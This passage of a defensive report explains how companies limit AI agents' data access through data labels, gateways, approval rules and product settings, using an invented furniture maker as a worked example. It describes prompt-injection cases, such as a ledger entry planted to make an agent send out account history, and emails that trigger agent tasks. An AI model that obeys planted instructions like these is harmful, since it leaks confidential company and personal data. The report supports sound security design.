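If the model received the data first, it could send it out before the limits took effect.

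Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent can initially contact the processor's support desk too, but it loses that permission before it sees the report, because the report is protected. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness blocks the attempt. The agent can still post its summary, but only to one finance channel and in a fixed format of statuses and totals, with no free text.

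An agent that loses a permission does not regain it during the task, even if a person approves. Protected data carried into a new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lifts them.

The ratchet is simpler than tracking values, but it blocks more. If the account manager's agent opens the margins file and her company's policy then removes its access to outside email, the agent can no longer send Alice even the time of a meeting. Silverlock acknowledges that broad policies block harmless work.

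### Missing labels and wrong labels

Any of these systems can fail if the data has the wrong label or none. Fides is now an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so whatever it returns loses both protections.

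The APPA system (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) handles this more safely. It treats unlabelled data as unknown and lets the agent continue until a sensitive action depends on the missing label. If no approved procedure can then supply the label, APPA refuses the action.

Wrong labels are harder to detect. A reader list copied from SharePoint includes any mistake in the sharing settings. The accidentally shared salary spreadsheet, for example, would have a label that permits sending salaries to any colleague. Integrity labels can also be wrong. GitHub's connector server labels files in private repositories as trusted, so an instruction that a colleague pasted into such a file from an outside email would count as trusted. The software that applies the labels can also have bugs, as the Copilot labelling fault showed.

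### Who may relax a restriction

Even with perfect labels, some legitimate messages will break the rules. For example, the finance director may want Alice to see one margin figure during a negotiation. Someone has to make an exception in such cases, because each new source the agent reads can only shorten the list of permitted readers.

When APPA refuses a call, it returns a list of possible remedies. The agent might complete a missing step, use an approved program to remove the sensitive parts, or request a ruling from a named authority. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the company decides beforehand what each one may approve. A ruling covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged. If the finance director approved one message to Alice, the next message containing margins would need a new ruling.

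Another remedy is to have a temporary branch of the agent read the risky data. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that needs facts from a public web page. The branch reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component, and the system discards everything else the branch read. A malicious page could still make the branch return a false severity level, so the company has to decide whether to trust that value.

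Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks and saw no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. Agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The suggested remedies account for much of APPA's usefulness. On 20 office scenarios, one model completed 88% of its runs with the full system but only 35% without them. The policies suited the scenarios, however, and a company would have to write its own.

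Prudentia offers a different kind of exception, in which the user vouches for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, she can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks a planted instruction in it, the agent will trust that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice attacks, yet in Anthropic's study of Claude Code most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar way to lift confidentiality from a whole document, because whether private information should be shared depends on the situation. Prudentia instead asks the user about each message.

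Someone who can read a file may not be the right person to approve its release. The account manager can reasonably approve the release of an email from her own client. But if the finance director is responsible for the margins file, a request to send it outside should go to the director, even when the agent is working for the manager. A list of who can read a file doesn't show who may release it, so the company has to record that separately.

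### What each party would have to pass on

No single party has everything it needs to enforce these rules.

| Party | What it knows | What it would have to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Data service | Who may read each item, and often who wrote it | Labels with every result; the members of a channel or mailing list |
| Agent platform | What the model has read and, in a design like CaMeL, where each value came from | A label with every call, and ideally with each argument |
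| Gateway | The results and calls that pass through it | Labels for services that supply none; a record of what the agent has read in the session |

Microsoft has built a prototype that passes this information through MCP's metadata fields. The server attaches labels to each result, and the agent platform attaches the combined labels to its next call. The server can also publish a rule for each tool. Under the rule for posting to Teams, a policy engine looks up the channel's members. It allows the post if the agent has read nothing untrusted or if every member may read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

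A rule that always compared the people allowed to read the data with the channel's members would stop the finance officer's agent from posting salaries in a shared channel. Silverlock also sees labels as a possible solution to that problem.

Support for labels is still limited. GitHub's MCP server can supply them, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, has experimental code that enforces them for some of that server's tools. Other platforms can ignore the extra fields, in which case the labels have no effect. Microsoft wants to work with the MCP community to make labels part of the standard.

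Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels for services that supply none. For each tool, someone has to describe the output, write code to carry labels from the arguments to the results, and choose or write a rule. A company with dozens of connectors would have to do this for hundreds of tools and update it whenever the tools changed.

Kravchenko and colleagues also place APPA's basic checks in a gateway. The gateway has to check what a call will read as well as what the agent has already read, because some tools read a file and email it in one step. The temporary branches need the agent platform, since only the platform controls what the model sees.

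A gateway that receives no labels from the platform can't determine which results went into a message. It has to treat every message as if it may contain anything the agent has read in that session, much as the Trust Ratchet does. Files that the user uploaded directly to the platform don't pass through the gateway, and neither does the answer on the user's screen, so only the agent platform could check that answer for a leak like EchoLeak.

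## Setting limits for three departments: a worked example

Few companies can yet track where every piece of data came from, so most have to build their limits from the settings of products they already use. This example shows how far those settings go. Larkfield is an invented furniture maker in Dublin with no gateway. Its staff sign in through Okta, keep their mail and files in Google Workspace, and run agents in ChatGPT Enterprise.

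Larkfield has six shared drives. Human resources staff can open Personnel, and finance staff can open Ledger. Sales staff and sales contractors can open Catalogue, Clients and Pricing. The directors can open Board, along with the drives of any department they run.

The directors have agreed on five rules:

- Personnel rule: only human resources' agents may read the Personnel drive.
- Board rule: no agent may read the Board drive, even for a director who can open it.
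- Finance mail rule: finance's agents may read mail but not send it.
- Sales mail rule: sales' agents may send mail outside the company only after approval.
- Contractor rule: sales contractors' agents may read Catalogue but not Clients or Pricing, although the contractors can open all three.

### Which product can express which rule

| Rule | Can express it | Cannot express it, and why |
|---|---|---|
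| Personnel | Google Workspace: only human resources staff are members of the drive | ChatGPT: its list of allowed drives is the same for every role |
| Board | ChatGPT: the owner leaves the drive off the list of allowed drives | Google Workspace: a director's agent has the director's own rights |
| Finance mail | Google Workspace: the finance department's accounts get a scope for reading mail and none for sending | ChatGPT: roles cover whole apps, and sending is on or off for everyone |
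| Sales mail | ChatGPT, roughly: it can ask before every message, internal ones included | Google Workspace: a scope for sending covers every recipient |
| Contractor | Neither, as long as the agent uses the contractor's ordinary account | Google Workspace: no Drive scope covers a single shared drive. ChatGPT: its drive list can't treat contractors differently from sales staff |

Okta can't express any of the five, because Google doesn't accept its grants for Gmail or Drive. It keeps the list of who belongs to which department. A gateway could check all five on each call if it could identify which drive a file belongs to.

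The personnel rule is the simplest, but it allows no exceptions. If the finance director needs the payroll file and the head of human resources adds her to Personnel, her agent can read the whole drive too. Larkfield would do better to keep payroll in a separate drive.

Only ChatGPT enforces the board rule, and it applies the rule to the drive, so a copy of the minutes that a director saves to his personal "My Drive" isn't covered. Larkfield can turn off ChatGPT's access to My Drive, but staff then can't use the agent on their own drafts. Any agent that reads the directors' mail can still reach board papers emailed to them. ChatGPT's list also doesn't restrict other agents, including Google's own if Larkfield turned them on.

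The mail rules for sales and finance conflict. Sales needs ChatGPT's sending action, which an administrator can only turn on for the whole workspace. OpenAI advises administrators to disable every action whose Google scope they don't want to approve, but disabling sending for finance would also stop sales from sending.

Suppose Larkfield leaves the action on and withholds the scope from finance. A finance clerk may then get an error only when she asks the agent to send something, which is what Larkfield wants. Or she may get an error when she first connects Gmail, in which case her agent can't read mail either. ChatGPT may also request one broad scope for both reading and sending, and Google can't separate the two. The Google administrator can look up the scopes ChatGPT has requested, and should test the setup with one finance account before relying on it.

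If that trial fails, Larkfield could turn off sending in ChatGPT's Gmail app and offer it through a separate custom app that only the sales role can use. This would work because ChatGPT's roles control access to whole apps. Someone would have to build or buy the app, which amounts to a small gateway, and OpenAI does not verify custom apps. But the app could check recipients, so sales staff would no longer have to approve internal messages.

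The finance mail rule would be easier to set in Claude, because its roles can block a single tool, provided the company-wide policy allows sending. The board rule would be harder, because Claude's content exclusions rely on Microsoft's sensitivity labels, which don't help with a Google drive.

The sales mail rule also doesn't say who must approve a message. In ChatGPT, the salesperson who asked for the message approves it. If the directors meant a manager, the approval prompt doesn't meet the rule. Someone also has to review Workspace Agents separately, because their builders choose when the agents ask for approval.

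### A second account for each contractor

ChatGPT's roles can give contractors the Drive app or withhold it, so a contractor's agent can read either all three sales drives or none. Taking Clients and Pricing off the drive list would block contractors' agents from those two drives, but it would also block the agents of Larkfield's own sales staff. Removing the contractors from the two drives at Google would satisfy the rule, but the contractors need those drives for their own work.

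These controls all fail because the agent uses the contractor's account, so Google can't treat the two differently. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can't use files that the connected Google account can't open, and a person with several accounts can choose which one to connect. Larkfield can therefore give each contractor a second Google account for the agent and make that account a member of Catalogue only.

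The contractor might still connect the ordinary account to Drive. To prevent this, the Google administrator puts the contractors' ordinary accounts in one organizational unit and the agent accounts in another. ChatGPT may request scopes for mail but not Drive in the unit for ordinary accounts, and a scope for reading Drive in the unit for agent accounts.

This is stronger protection than a list in ChatGPT, because a thief with the agent account's token could read Catalogue but not the other two drives. However, Larkfield may have to pay for extra accounts, and it has to close two accounts when a contractor leaves. A contractor who is allowed to share files could share a price list with the agent account, so the managers of Clients and Pricing should turn that ability off. Even then, a contractor could download a file and upload it to ChatGPT by hand.

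### The settings in order

Larkfield closes access before it opens any, so that nobody connects an account under looser settings.

1. The ChatGPT workspace owner turns off the Gmail and Google Drive apps until the other steps are complete.
2. The heads of department check who belongs to their drives, and the company secretary checks Board. The head of human resources removes everyone outside the department from Personnel.
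3. The Okta administrator creates a group for each department and one for the contractors, and syncs the groups to ChatGPT.
4. The Google Workspace administrator sorts accounts into matching organizational units and creates the contractors' agent accounts.
5. The same administrator limits apps that nobody has reviewed to basic sign-in details, and blocks any other agent products that staff have already connected. Without this step, a director could connect an unknown agent to the Board drive.
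6. The Google administrator sets ChatGPT to "Specific Google data" in each unit, with the scopes in the table below.
7. The ChatGPT owner creates the roles and assigns them to the groups. The human resources role gets Drive, and the others get Drive and Gmail.
8. The owner enables only reading actions in Drive, enables reading and sending in Gmail, and disables new actions in both. For Gmail, the owner also chooses "Allow read actions", which makes ChatGPT ask before it sends anything.
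9. The owner lists the allowed drives, leaving out Board, turns off My Drive, and limits connections to accounts on Larkfield's own domain.
10. The owner turns the two apps on for a few test accounts, and for everyone else once the tests succeed.

| Organizational unit | What ChatGPT may request |
|---|---|
| Human resources | Reading Drive |
| Finance | Reading Drive, reading mail |
| Sales | Reading Drive, reading mail, sending mail |
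| Contractors' ordinary accounts | Reading mail, sending mail |
| Contractors' agent accounts | Reading Drive |

None of the five rules covers mail for human resources, so its agents don't get any.

Some of these steps require specific administrator rights. In Google Workspace, steps 5 and 6 need the "Service Settings" privilege. In ChatGPT, only workspace owners can create and assign custom roles, so an ordinary admin can't do step 7.

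In step 6, the allowed scopes have to include the ones ChatGPT needs for Google sign-in, or nobody can connect. While an administrator is editing the setting, Google lists every scope the app has ever requested. That list may differ from the scopes the company allows, which appear under "View details".

### When someone changes jobs

Dana, also fictional, is a salesperson at Larkfield. Her agent can do only what her rights at Google (U), the scopes for her organizational unit (S) and ChatGPT's settings (P) all allow. An asterisk marks an action she must approve.

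```
U = {Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail, send mail}
S = {all six drives, read mail, send mail}
P = {Personnel, Ledger, Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail, send mail*}

U ∩ S ∩ P = {Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail, send mail*}
```

ChatGPT's settings would let her agent read the Personnel and Ledger drives, because the drive list is the same for everyone. The agent can't read them only because she doesn't have rights to them in Google.

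Dana then moves to finance. The Okta administrator changes her group, the drive managers change her drives, and the Google administrator moves her account to the finance unit:

```
U = {Ledger, read mail, send mail}
S = {all six drives, read mail}
P = as before

U ∩ S ∩ P = {Ledger, read mail}
```

Dana can still send mail herself, but her agent can't. This result depends on all three people completing their steps. If the Google administrator forgets to move her account, S still includes sending, and the result is {Ledger, read mail, send mail*}. Her agent could then read the accounts and, with one careless click from Dana, email them out of the company. Her Okta group would still look correct, so Larkfield should either sync its organizational units with Okta or put the Google step on the checklist for every move.

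The Google administrator should also cancel ChatGPT's access to Dana's account, so that she reconnects under the finance settings instead of using the token from her old job. If an owner assigned her a ChatGPT role directly, she keeps it when she leaves the sales group.

The calculation above covers only new requests. OpenAI notes that disconnecting a Google app does not delete existing chats or saved memories, so a chat in which Dana's agent summarised the Pricing drive will still contain the prices.

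Now suppose that Dana works half the week in each department and belongs to both groups. Her drives add up:

```
U = {Ledger, Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail, send mail}

account in the finance unit:  {Ledger, Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail}
account in the sales unit:    {Ledger, Catalogue, Clients, Pricing, read mail, send mail*}
```

A Google account can belong to only one organizational unit at a time, so the administrator has to choose between finance and sales. Choosing finance keeps the finance mail rule in place, but Dana has to send her sales mail by hand. Choosing sales would break the finance mail rule.

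If Larkfield used roles in Claude to control sending, nobody would have to make that choice, but Dana would get the looser of her two roles' settings. Larkfield could again fix this by creating a separate group and role for people who work in both departments, an approach Anthropic also teaches in its administrator course.

In Claude, a directory sync can also undo a member's "Custom" account type, which role limits depend on. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* warns that this can happen at the next full sync after a company maps its directory groups to account types. To prevent this, the company has to put the member in a directory group mapped to "Custom".

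### Testing each rule

Administrators tend to trust settings that they haven't checked. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, which the research firm EMA ran for the security company Cequence. In the survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make that true. Cequence benefits from this result, but testing takes little enough effort to be worthwhile anyway.

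Larkfield needs at least one request per rule that should succeed and one that should fail.

| Rule | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | A human resources officer asks for a summary of a test letter in Personnel | A salesperson pastes the link to the same letter and asks for a summary |
| Board | The finance director asks about a test file in Ledger | The finance director asks about a test file in Board |
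| Finance mail | A finance clerk asks for a summary of a test email | The clerk asks the agent to reply to it |
| Sales mail | A salesperson asks the agent to email an outside test address and approves the prompt | The salesperson makes the same request and declines the prompt |
| Contractor | A contractor, with the agent account connected, asks about a test file in Catalogue | The contractor asks about a test file in Pricing |

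Whoever tests the board and contractor rules must be able to open the forbidden file in a browser. If the finance director couldn't open the Board file herself, Google's sharing settings would block ChatGPT too, and the test would pass even if ChatGPT's drive list were wrong. The contractor should also try to connect an ordinary account to the Drive app, and the attempt should fail.

A refusal in the chat doesn't prove that access is blocked, because the model may have declined despite having access, or searched badly and missed the file. Pasting a direct link to the file rules out a failed search. Each test file should also contain a unique phrase so that the tester can tell whether the agent has read it. OpenAI points out that finding a file's name does not show that ChatGPT retrieved its contents. A name can still reveal sensitive information, such as "Redundancies, March", so the tester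 should record any that appear. For mail, the tester should check the outside test inbox, whatever the agent reports.

A test run too soon after a change can also mislead, because some of Google's settings may not take effect for up to 24 hours. Each test should start in a new conversation, because an old one may already contain the file's text.

Larkfield should go through the list again whenever it changes a setting, and repeat the sales mail test in scheduled tasks and Workspace Agents, where approvals can work differently. ChatGPT can also start a task when a new email arrives in a connected Gmail account. A stranger can trigger such a task by emailing a salesperson, so Larkfield should make sure such tasks can't send replies without approval.

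### Who is accountable for the data

The Personnel drive and the mailboxes hold a lot of personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is the controller. An employer that gives AI agents to its staff is normally the controller. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor, and Google, OpenAI and Okta would normally be Larkfield's processors.

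Article 28 requires a contract between controller and processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions and needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as a gateway that holds its customers' tokens. If a processor starts to decide what to use the data for, the law treats it as a controller for that use. When an employee connects an AI product that nobody at Larkfield has approved, there is probably no Article 28 contract, which is another reason to restrict unreviewed apps.

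Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. If contractors' agents only need product details, letting the agents read every client's file is hard to justify, even though the contractors can open those files themselves. Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Larkfield's written rules, settings and dated test results would help it do so.

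Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and lets them consider cost. It doesn't prescribe where to set a limit, so Larkfield may choose either a second account or a gateway. It lists regular testing among these measures, so the test list is part of Larkfield's legal duties.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, takes a stronger view of the employer's responsibility. Interviewed in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), he argues that deploying an agent doesn't transfer accountability, so "the vendor is never the answer". That goes too far under the GDPR, because processors have their own duties and can be liable for breaking them. If a coding error at OpenAI opened the Board drive to agents, OpenAI might well share the blame. But Larkfield can't excuse a badly chosen setting by pointing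 out that the vendor offered it.

Inside the company, Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved an agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. At Larkfield, the head of sales would be responsible for the decision to let agents write to clients, and the head of security for making sure the approval prompt appears.

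To investigate a mistake, Larkfield has to be able to find out what an agent did. In October 2026, Illumio published a survey on this of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz reports that 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The respondents came from 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). While 69% thought limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

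Illumio sells software that limits what systems can reach, so it benefits from these findings. "Every action" is also a demanding standard. But the respondents were judging their own companies and had little reason to understate what they could do, so the share that could pass an audit may be below 49%.

In a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, 40% of organizations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*). One likely cause is that 53% of engineers log their agents' actions under their own identities. The survey covered software development, but Larkfield has the same problem with its files. Dana's agent uses her account, so a record that Dana opened a client's file may not show whether she or the agent opened it. An investigator would have to compare it with ChatGPT's own records. The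 contractors' agents have their own accounts, so Google's log already distinguishes the files they open from those the contractors open.
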